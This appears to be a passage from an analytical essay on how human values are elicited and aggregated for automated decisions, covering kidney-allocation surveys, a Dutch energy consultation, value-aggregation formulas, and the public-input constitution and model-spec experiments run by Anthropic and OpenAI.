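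Flanigan and Si model this step by changing the rule's decision in that one case and holding its decisions everywhere else fixed. A priority is separable if it favours the change by the same amount whatever happens elsewhere. Saving the larger group is separable, since the sizes of the two groups in front of the trolley do not depend on what happens to other people. Proportionality is inseparable, because whether sparing this group makes the harm more even depends on who bears it in all the other cases.

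A kidney example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a region has four kidneys to allocate, and each has two candidates, one from the north and one from the south. A resident wants half of the kidneys to go to each area. Following the formula that Flanigan and Si use for proportionality, her satisfaction falls with the square of the distance between the north's share and one half. Asked about one kidney, she has to consider what might happen to the other three:

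| Kidneys going north among the other three | Satisfaction if this one goes north | Satisfaction if it goes south | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/16 | −4/16 | North, by 3/16 |
| 1 | 0 | −1/16 | North, by 1/16 |
| 2 | −1/16 | 0 | South, by 1/16 |
| 3 | −4/16 | −1/16 | South, by 3/16 |

There is one way for none of the other three kidneys to go north, three ways for one to, three ways for two and one way for all three. If she gives these eight possibilities equal weight, the reasons for north and south cancel exactly, so her strong wish for an even split has no effect on her answer.

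Now suppose that she also cares slightly about years of life gained, and that the northern patient would gain one more year in each of the four cases. She picks the northern patient every time, so software that learns from her answers sends all four kidneys north. No split could be worse by her own standard of proportionality. The software still predicts her choices correctly when tested, because the test uses the same kind of question that failed to reveal her priority.

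Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly inseparable priorities do not affect how people compare single cases, so asking for more of these comparisons does not help. Software cannot detect that a person has such a priority, even if its designers know that she might. Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but software that assumes priorities are separable misinterprets those answers and can learn a badly distorted rule.

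The proof depends on how people fill in the missing cases. Flanigan and Si assume that no background counts for more than another. A real respondent might instead think of current practice, and favour the south if she knows that the north already gets most of the kidneys. Designers can also include some of the background in the question. The food charity's comparisons showed each recipient's recent donations, so participants could favour those that had received little. This makes a concern for even distribution at least partly visible in their answers, although participants still don't see the overall pattern that the finished rule would produce.

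### Torn or indifferent

Separable priorities can also cause difficulty, because they may conflict. A person may find it impossible to choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers because she has powerful reasons on both sides. She may also find it impossible to choose between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, but because she has hardly any reason to care.

A standard choice model cannot tell the two situations apart, because it uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose the reasons add up to 0.45 for one option and 0.40 for the other in the first case, and to 0.06 and 0.01 in the second. The difference is 0.05 in both, so the standard model predicts the same behaviour. Flanigan and Si's model keeps the reasons for each side separate, so it can also use their combined total, which is 0.85 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. It treats a low total as indifference and a high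 total with a relatively small difference as conflict.

If the survey requires an answer anyway, people might resolve the conflict by choosing at random, leaning towards one side or following their most important value. Flanigan and Si simulated such respondents and found that the software's errors grew considerably on some measures and modestly on others. When the simulated respondents could report that they were unable to decide, the software needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences accurately. These reports helped even when they did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

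The gain makes sense. A forced choice of patient A shows that A probably ranks higher, but not by how much. "I can't decide" can show that the reasons nearly balance, which narrows down the possible weights much more. But the simulated respondents reported indecision as the model assumes. Real people might also choose that option to avoid an unpleasant question or finish sooner, and a model that treated those answers as real indecision would learn the wrong weights.

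*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment by McElfresh and colleagues in which respondents could flip a coin between two patients. People chose the coin across most kinds of case. Language models given the same option hardly ever did, and replacing it with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

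When they had to choose a patient, the language models were also much more uniform than people. Over 14 cases, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of each model's answers. The human figure reflects disagreement among many people, while each model's figure comes from querying one model 60 times. The comparison therefore doesn't measure indecision, since people can disagree even when each is sure of their answer. It does show that a single language model's answers are a poor substitute for surveying a divided public. On the pairs that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be hard, most models often sided against the human majority, giving more weight to years gained and working hours and less to waiting time.

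Training on human answers helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues took 132 people's decisions on 40 cases each, trained four small language models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. When flipping a coin was an allowed answer, the best model's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent, about the same as a simple neural network trained only on these data. The models also began to flip the coin, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the training examples described the patients but not the respondent, and different people hesitate over different cases.

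## A Dutch energy consultation: values read from choices and reasons

The kidney surveys recorded choices without reasons, so they could not show whether a changed answer meant carelessness or a change of mind. In spring 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held a consultation on energy policy that recorded both choices and reasons. Researchers have since used the data to estimate what each participant values and to try out several ways of combining the estimates.

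### Points and reasons

The municipality used participatory value evaluation, an online format in which citizens divide a limited budget among policy options and can explain their choices in writing. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) report in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that the municipality wanted to involve residents and avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. In the consultation, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six options developed in consultation with 45 citizens.

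| Option | Average points | Value mentioned most often in the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | Leadership (349 mentions) |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | Self-determination (305) |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness (102) |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Nature and landscape (269) |
| Focus on energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness (89) |
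| Become a major supplier to the Netherlands | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness (58) |

(The averages add up to only 93, presumably because some people left points unspent.)

Participants could give a reason for each option they supported, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 reasons. The value models cover only these 876 people, who may well differ from the 500 participants who wrote none. Those 500 still influenced the average points.

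Four annotators marked words that pointed to values in the reasons and settled on a list of 18 values. To keep the demonstration simple, Liscio and colleagues used only values with at least 250 mentions. They also dropped "necessity", which had 431 mentions, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value. That left cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

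These five account for 47 per cent of all the annotations. Fair distribution of benefits and burdens (185 mentions) and equality (113) fell below the threshold, though they might have passed it if combined into a single value. A resident's model therefore cannot include a concern about who has to live next to the wind turbines, even if that is what she cares about most.

Some of the remaining labels add little information beyond the choices themselves, so they don't help much with the next decision. For example, 76 per cent of mentions of leadership explain support for "the municipality takes the lead", and 78 per cent of mentions of self-determination explain support for "residents do it themselves".

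### When choices and reasons conflict

Liscio and colleagues estimate how each person ranks the five values. They start from a table, the same for everybody, that links a value to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mention the value. The simplest method uses only the person's choices. For each value, it adds up the points the person gave to the options linked to it, then ranks the values by their totals.

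This works badly with the Dutch data. Cost-effectiveness is linked to every option, so it gets all the points and comes first, or joint first, for every resident. The two most popular options, municipal leadership and self-reliance, are linked to all five values, so a resident who puts all 100 points on either one gets a five-way tie.

The written reasons can break such ties. When they contradict the ranking, Liscio and colleagues give the reasons priority. They draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. If a choice came from weighing values, those values should appear in the person's explanation.

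Suppose a resident gives 60 points to municipal leadership and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the first choice, writing that somebody has to take charge, which counts as a mention of leadership. Her choices alone put cost-effectiveness and landscape above leadership. Because she mentioned neither, the method concludes that they were not why she supported municipal leadership, and deletes their links to that option:

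| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

A tie-breaking rule then puts leadership first, because it is the only one of the three top values that she mentioned. Leadership is plausible in first place, but the order below it is arbitrary. Cooperation now ranks above cost-effectiveness, although she mentioned neither, because the correction only deletes links for values that had ranked above leadership.

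Another rule compares the reasons that a person gives for different options. Suppose she supports municipal leadership because she values leadership, and local self-reliance because she values self-determination. The two reasons seem to put different values first, so the rule counts each value only towards the option that she used it to explain. The full method applies this rule, then the correction for conflicts with choices, then the tie-breaker.

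Giving reasons priority is debatable. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning, which would mean that people come up with many of their explanations afterwards. Liscio and colleagues reply that they want to support public deliberation, not to model how individuals reach moral decisions. But one staff member at the food charity preferred the model built from her choices to the rule she had written herself, so always trusting what people say about their values would have meant using the rule she liked less.

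### Comparison with human judges

To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They could also call the values equal or answer "I do not know". The researchers drew the pairs of values from cases where the methods disagreed.

Excluding the "I do not know" answers left 766 of 1,047 judgements. Both evaluators had judged 269 comparisons, and they agreed on 122 of them (45 per cent). Their kappa score was 0.247, where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. On those 122 comparisons, the full method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone did.

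That is a large improvement over a weak baseline, since choices alone gave everyone the same top value. Ranking values by how often a person mentioned them did almost as well as the full method, so the points added little once the reasons were available. Used on its own, the rule that compares reasons across options did slightly worse than choices alone.

The evaluators also read the same reasons that the methods used. If they trusted the reasons more than the points, they would favour methods that give the reasons more weight. Their frequent disagreement suggests that the texts often leave a person's priorities unclear, even to readers who know the subject. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that consulting the participants would be the most effective check, but nobody asked them whether they recognised their own rankings.

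### Asking about the mismatches

They did propose a way to involve participants. Software would find the people whose choices and reasons conflict most and prompt them to check its interpretation of their reasons. Their corrections would improve how it interprets everyone else's reasons, so consulting a few well-chosen participants might be enough.

Liscio and colleagues simulated this with the completed survey. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to recognise the five values in the texts, starting with the annotators' labels for 10 per cent of the participants available for training. In each round they added the labels for 39 more participants, choosing those whose ranking from their choices differed most from the ranking from their reasons. For comparison, they also tried choosing participants at random and choosing the texts the model was least certain about.

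The proposed strategy showed no significant advantage over either alternative. All three improved quickly, and with about 30 per cent of the reasons labelled, they approached the accuracy of a model trained on all the available data. That model was moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.64 out of 1, a measure that is lowered by both missed values and false alarms.

The strategy tended to select people who had written little. When someone gives few reasons, the ranking based on them is full of ties, so it looks very different from the ranking based on points even if the person sees no conflict. Large mismatches were also common. On a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 20 (every pair reversed), the average gap between a person's two rankings was 8.

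The simulation included no conversations. The "answers" were labels that the annotators had already supplied, so the null result concerns the choice of training examples. It is still unknown whether residents would change their points, their reasons or neither if shown a mismatch.

### Choosing how much outliers count

A municipality with 876 rankings still needs some way to summarise them. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the consensus that lies closest to everybody, with an adjustable definition of "closest". For a single value, let $x_i$ be the weight that citizen $i$ gives it, $w_i$ that citizen's influence and $c$ the consensus. The method picks the $c$ that minimises

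$$U_p(c) = \left(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-c|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The root doesn't affect which $c$ gives the minimum, so for any finite $p$ this amounts to minimising the sum of the distances, each raised to the power $p$. In the full method, the sum also runs over all the values. A separate calculation of the same kind combines people's views on which values bear on which options.

Suppose three citizens with equal influence give nature and landscape weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Three candidates for the consensus compare as follows, with the best figure in each column in bold:

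| Consensus | Distances to the three citizens | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.38** | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.41 | **0.4** |

The consensus is 0.2, the median, at $p=1$ and 0.4, the mean, at $p=2$. Higher powers give the largest distance more weight, so the consensus moves to about 0.46 at $p=3$ and approaches 0.5, halfway between the extremes, as $p$ goes to infinity.

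Which of these results is right depends on how much a large loss for one person should count against small losses for several others. That is an ethical question, which the three citizens' answers cannot settle. Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p=1$ utilitarian because it minimises the total distance from the consensus, and $p=\infty$ egalitarian because it minimises the largest distance between any one person and the consensus.

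Both extremes have drawbacks. At $p=1$ the strength of the third citizen's dissent has no effect, since she could have answered 0.3 instead of 0.9 without changing the result. At $p=\infty$ the number of people who hold a view has no effect, so if a thousand citizens answer 0.1 and one answers 0.9, the consensus is 0.5. Setting $p=\infty$ also rewards exaggeration. The third citizen in the example could move the egalitarian consensus from 0.5 to 0.55 by claiming a weight of 1.0, while the median would stay the same.

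The label "utilitarian" also depends on how one measures dissatisfaction. If being twice as far from the consensus is four times as bad, the mean, not the median, minimises total dissatisfaction. So whoever sets $p$ makes an assumption about people's feelings as well as a moral choice.

The egalitarian setting, $p=\infty$, is least useful for yes-or-no judgements. Each Dutch model uses a 1 or a 0 to record whether a value is relevant to an option. At $p=1$ the consensus follows the majority, and at $p=2$ it equals the share of people who consider the value relevant. At $p=\infty$ a single dissenter makes the consensus 0.5, whether everyone else in the municipality said yes or no.

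### A taxonomy of aggregation methods

The ethical principle is one of four design choices by which Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, classify ways of combining value systems:

| Design choice | Alternatives | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the values | Each person's own, or one for everybody | Use people's own meanings if they differ only slightly; otherwise, agree on a definition first |
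| Ethical principle | Utilitarian, egalitarian or something in between | Use the utilitarian setting for broadly similar views and the egalitarian one where minorities need special care |
| Scope | General-purpose or tailored to one kind of decision | Tailor the method when the stakes are high and there is money to do so |
| Route to agreement | Calculation or deliberation | Consider a citizens' panel if collecting data on everyone's values costs too much |

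In this scheme, Lera-Leri and colleagues' method is a general-purpose calculation that lets people use their own interpretations and does not fix the ethical principle.

People can interpret the same value differently, which is a problem even before anyone chooses a $p$. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. Averaging the two interpretations could produce one that nobody holds. The researchers suggest splitting the label into public security and personal security, so that the disagreement appears as a difference in priorities. Deliberation could also help people agree on what they mean before anyone combines their answers, although group discussion has its own biases.

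For a tailored method, they propose to minimise differences in decisions rather than in weights. In a participatory budget, where residents vote on how to spend public money, each person's value system would fund a certain set of projects. The best consensus would be the one whose set comes closest to everyone's own. This makes sense because a large difference in weights may have no practical effect. In the kidney exchange, for example, very different scores that gave the same ranking matched nearly the same patients.

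Their advice on turnout is less convincing. In 2023 about 6.5 per cent of Paris residents took part in the city's participatory budget, and wealthier people tend to be over-represented in such votes. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest a $p$ between the extremes to strengthen the voices of poorer residents. But a higher $p$ favours people with unusual views, whatever their income, and it cannot recover the views of residents who didn't take part. Giving each poorer participant a larger $w_i$ would address the imbalance more directly, and the formula already allows this.

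### Several value systems for one society

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used the same 876 Dutch models to test their alternative to a single consensus, in which people form groups around agreements that all members can accept. The strictest limit on disagreement produced 45 groups, most of them tiny, alongside one large group. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. When there were eight groups, becoming a major energy supplier was one group's favourite option and another's least favourite, a split that a single consensus would hide.

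The participants had not stated how far they were willing to move, so the researchers set the tolerances themselves from the distances between people's models. They report much better results for individuals than the single-consensus method achieved, but some of the improvement follows from the design. The consensus of a small group of similar people can be closer to its members' models than the consensus of one group of 876. The researchers also measure satisfaction with the same squared-distance formula that their method maximises within each group, whereas the utilitarian version of the single-consensus method minimises unsquared distances.

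They suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas. This would only work if people with similar values live near one another.

Other recent work learns the groups directly from choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. Their software learned one meaning of each value for the whole society and a separate set of weights for each group. It assigned each traveller to the group whose weights best fitted their choices.

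| Value systems | Average share of a traveller's choices reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 81.5% |
| 3 | 84.5% |

When the software divided the travellers into three groups, about 262 belonged to one that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 to one that mostly wanted to save time and 38 to one that mostly wanted to save money. The software had no data on the purpose of the trips, but the groups partly reflect it. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time-saving group, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample.

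The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own index, which measures how distinct and representative the groups are, but the researchers preferred three because two groups hardly improved on one. Extra groups would have improved the fit somewhat in any case, since each traveller joins the group that fits best.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that everyone shares the same meaning of each value, while groups differ in their priorities. This simplification is reasonable for train journeys, where a shorter trip saves everyone time. It would fail for security in a debate about guns, where people mainly disagree about what "security" means.

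### Are values labels with weights?

All these methods describe a value by a short label and a person by how important each value is to them. In the Dutch annotations, a single label can cover conflicting views. "Nature and landscape" covers both concern for the environment and dislike of turbines on the horizon, so two residents who disagree about a wind farm could both rank that value first. Another of the 18 original labels, for views on the market, covered both praise and criticism of market forces.

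Letting software learn what a label means can make this worse. When the software fitted a single value system to all the Swiss travellers, it put almost all the weight on comfort. The researchers had defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains, but they hadn't specified which route was more comfortable in the 28 per cent of cases where one had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. They suspect that the software exploited this gap. Its inputs also included prices and travel times, so "comfort" may have come to mean whatever predicted people's choices.

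Weights raise a separate problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* adds up weighted values because this is simple and easy to interpret, but some reasonable priorities do not fit the formula. Suppose three energy plans score as follows out of 10:

| Plan | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

A resident who refuses to sacrifice either value completely picks plan C. No set of weights can reproduce her choice, however much data is collected about her choices, because the formula always ranks A or B above C. If cost-effectiveness has weight $w$ and landscape has weight $1-w$, plan C always scores 4, while A scores $10w$ and B scores $10(1-w)$. The scores of A and B add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

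The same weight can also mean different things. In a second case study, Lera-Leri and colleagues set a country's weight for religiosity equal to the share of its survey respondents who call religion important. Czechia's weight is 0.22 because about a fifth of its respondents did so, but a typical Czech may not give religion a fifth of the weight in a decision.

The Dutch models rank values instead of giving them numerical weights, but every pair of values must be either ordered or tied, so the models cannot represent a person torn between two values. The aggregation formula then treats places in the ranking as numbers. Moving a value from first place to second counts as much as moving it from fourth to fifth, even if the resident cares much more about the first change.

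How long a ranking remains valid is also uncertain. Liscio and colleagues expect values to guide long-term policy because people's priorities among them tend to be stable. Yet in the doctoral dissertation *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio defends the proposition that people construct these priorities when they make a decision. Both could be true if broad priorities last while their application changes. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of somebody who normally puts freedom before safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A municipality would therefore have to ask its residents again for a decision about housing rather than reuse their energy rankings.

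## Written principles drawn from public votes

Researchers can ask people to write principles and vote on each other's, instead of inferring values from their choices. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, used this approach to draft a constitution for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues believe this model was the first to be fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

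### How a constitution trains a model

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, needs a list of principles and a large set of prompts, each with two possible answers. For each prompt, a language model picks the answer that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Principles affect the main model only through these choices, which train a preference model that rewards some answers more than others during the main model's training.

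Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, says the company ran the experiment because its developers had an outsized role in choosing the values of its model Claude. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution Claude used at the time, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### Recruitment and voting

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Pilots without this filter had produced off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans already knew of ChatGPT in March 2023. But knowing of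 a product is a much weaker condition than reading about the technology and discussing it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American.

They voted on Polis, a platform for consulting large groups. Its creators made it open source in 2016 at the request of Taiwan's government, according to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases. Users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. In this version, each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. The participants did not discuss the statements with each other.

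Staff supplied 21 seed statements as examples, because people in pilots without them had often been confused. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Some of these removals were judgement calls. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model the ability to report anything, although the statement does express a view about how AI should behave.

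The seed statements seem to have made a material difference to the finished constitution, although Huang and colleagues think this unlikely because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Nine of the 21 seeds appear in the constitution almost word for word, alone or merged with other statements, and staff had adapted five of those nine from Anthropic's own constitution. Participants voted for these statements, so they belong in the result, but part of the overlap between the two constitutions comes from the staff's choice of examples.

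### The bridging score

Polis scores statements by how much agreement they get across groups with different opinions. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes how the software finds these groups. Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members before staff removed invalid participants.

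The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the bridging score that Polis uses. For a statement $s$, let $A_g$ be the number of people in group $g$ who agree and $N_g$ the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The score multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

$$B(s)=\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted yet a rate of one half and keep the first few votes from producing an extreme rate. The table applies the formula to two statements from the experiment, using invented vote counts.

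| Statement | Agree in first group | Agree in second group | Agree overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be respectful | 82 of 90 | 43 of 48 | 91% | 83/92 × 44/50 = 0.79 |
| AI should put the common good before individual rights | 76 of 90 | 19 of 48 | 69% | 77/92 × 20/50 = 0.33 |

With these votes, the second statement would easily win a majority, but its bridging score is low because most of the second group does not support it. In the real experiment, this statement and one that put individual liberty before collective welfare both failed for lack of agreement across the groups. The constitution therefore takes no position on the conflict between liberty and welfare.

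*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, and since no group's agreement rate can exceed 1, each statement needed at least about 72 per cent support in both groups.

But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of each group, and all its members reject a statement that everyone else agrees with. The statement still scores about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. A religious minority could easily be in this position. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

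The agreement needed to reach a given score also rises with the number of groups. If support is equal across groups, a score of 0.72 requires about 85 per cent agreement in each group when there are two groups and 92 per cent when there are four. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups.

### Nine choices between the votes and the model

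Anthropic published a list of the judgement calls its staff had made. Combined with the paper, it shows at least nine between the votes and the finished model:

| Choice | What staff did |
|---|---|
| Cleaning | Removed participants and comments they considered invalid |
| Grouping | Used Polis's standard method, which produced two groups |
| Scoring | Ranked statements by the bridging score instead of overall agreement |
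| Cut-off | Took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution |
| Merging | Combined duplicates and similar ideas |
| Rewording | Turned statements such as "AI should be respectful" into instructions for choosing between answers |
| Weighting | Gave the principles no weights or order of priority |
| Prompts | Trained on the same prompts as for Anthropic's own constitution |
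| Balance | Reduced the influence of harmlessness data after early versions proved annoying |

(One early version replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses.)

The cut-off depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on any view of how much agreement is enough. Many statements also scored close to the cut-off, since the median score was 0.70. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, so sampling error alone could move a typical score near the cut-off by about 0.05 in either direction, and chance probably decided whether some statements were included.

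Merging similar statements affected how much each idea counted. For example, three statements against racism or sexism became one principle. Staff did not want an idea to gain weight merely because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions, although Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would have preserved majority opinion better in some sense, and it is not sure it made the right trade-off.

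Rewording turned absolute rules into comparisons. "AI should be law-abiding" became an instruction to choose the response that is "as law abiding as possible", which still favours one response when both are unlawful. Another reworded principle, to choose the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", may have changed what the training rewarded, because it favours answers that describe the model as improving. When researchers asked the resulting model whether it could learn new things, its answer was that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve". The answer from the model trained on Anthropic's constitution was that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new information. Huang and colleagues present the first answer as consistent with the public constitution, but it is less accurate than the second, and the same constitution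 contains several principles about truthfulness.

Anthropic says reusing the prompts was likely a mistake, because some public principles may not be relevant to any of the prompts. Such a principle could have little effect even if many people voted for it.

### Two constitutions and two models

The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. By the staff's count, about half of the concepts overlap. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid. Only Anthropic's constitution warns against giving an impression of medical authority. It also has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds, while the public version has none. A seed statement in favour of respecting non-Western perspectives was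 left out of the public version, though a sample from another country might have kept it.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, one of its smaller models, and the constitution was the only difference between them. Their scores were close:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
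| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The Elo points come from people who compared the models' answers side by side. A lead of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant. It is also unclear whether a higher score is better, because they call the measure harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the table.

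The models differed most clearly in social bias. The BBQ benchmark asks questions without giving enough information to answer them, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, where the principle about accessibility may have helped. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. The comparison used one model per constitution, so it does not show how much the scores would vary if Anthropic repeated the training.

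To measure political leaning, the researchers compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

The public model refused more often to give an opinion, probably because of its principles about impartiality, and refusing makes a model look less like a survey respondent. This could explain why a model built from public input scored lower on this test. The constitution was meant to record people's views on how a chatbot should handle politics, not their political views, so the lower score could mean that the model behaves as participants asked.

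Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing and evaluating constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far models follow specific principles. The direct evidence that the principles carry through to the model is a set of example answers to prompts. Two of the researchers wrote these prompts after reading both constitutions, aiming to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model responded that it had no view. Such examples show that the constitution can affect answers, but not how often it does.

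### Are the winning principles too vague?

The public constitution includes instructions to choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most acceptable" and is "most worthwhile". The bridging score favours statements like these because hardly anybody votes against them, whereas a statement that settles a dispute tends to lose one side's support. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle and still disagree about how a model should apply it.

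One reply is that general principles can still work. *C3AI* cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, although specific principles helped steer finer details of behaviour. In another example, the public model, whose principles include "Choose the response that is least scary", declined to write a very scary story about death, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one.

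The example shows that a vague principle can change behaviour, but it also supports the objection. Somebody who votes for AI to be less scary might be thinking of threats or of machines taking over, and might not mind a ghost story. In training, a language model grades the responses, and its interpretation of the voters' words largely determines what the principle covers.

Conflicts between principles leave even more to the model. Another principle favours the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", which seems to support telling the ghost story. The constitution does not rank its principles. Huang and colleagues say that making such trade-offs will need much more human input, and suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

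### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI took this approach in a study of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose best answer may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. They also scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote their own.

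The participants ranked the answers without reviewing the Spec itself. To compare their rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had the language model GPT-5 Thinking use it to rank the same answers. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

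The 80 per cent agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as how often two participants agreed with each other or how well the model would have matched them without the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, and that parts of the Spec are open to several readings.

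OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, which was automated, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested amendments, and software tested whether the amended Spec produced rankings closer to the participants' own. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But reading every response would be impractical with many more participants.

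Some proposals clarified the Spec's wording, while others changed its principles. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short second-hand news summary, says that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. However, politics was one of the subjects on which OpenAI was most cautious, and its reviewers considered whether more permissive rules could allow mass manipulation.

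OpenAI made the final decisions through internal review. It says that participants judged individual answers and did not necessarily consider wider effects, such as political persuasion targeted at large numbers of people, or children's safety when models write erotica. These concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI could have explained them to participants and asked again. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale of public power, the study belongs at the lowest level with any public role, because it only informed OpenAI.

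### When all the answers are alike

Rankings show only which of the offered answers people prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others a secular one. If a language model writes every candidate reply and all of them are secular, the rankings will not show that anyone wanted a religious one.

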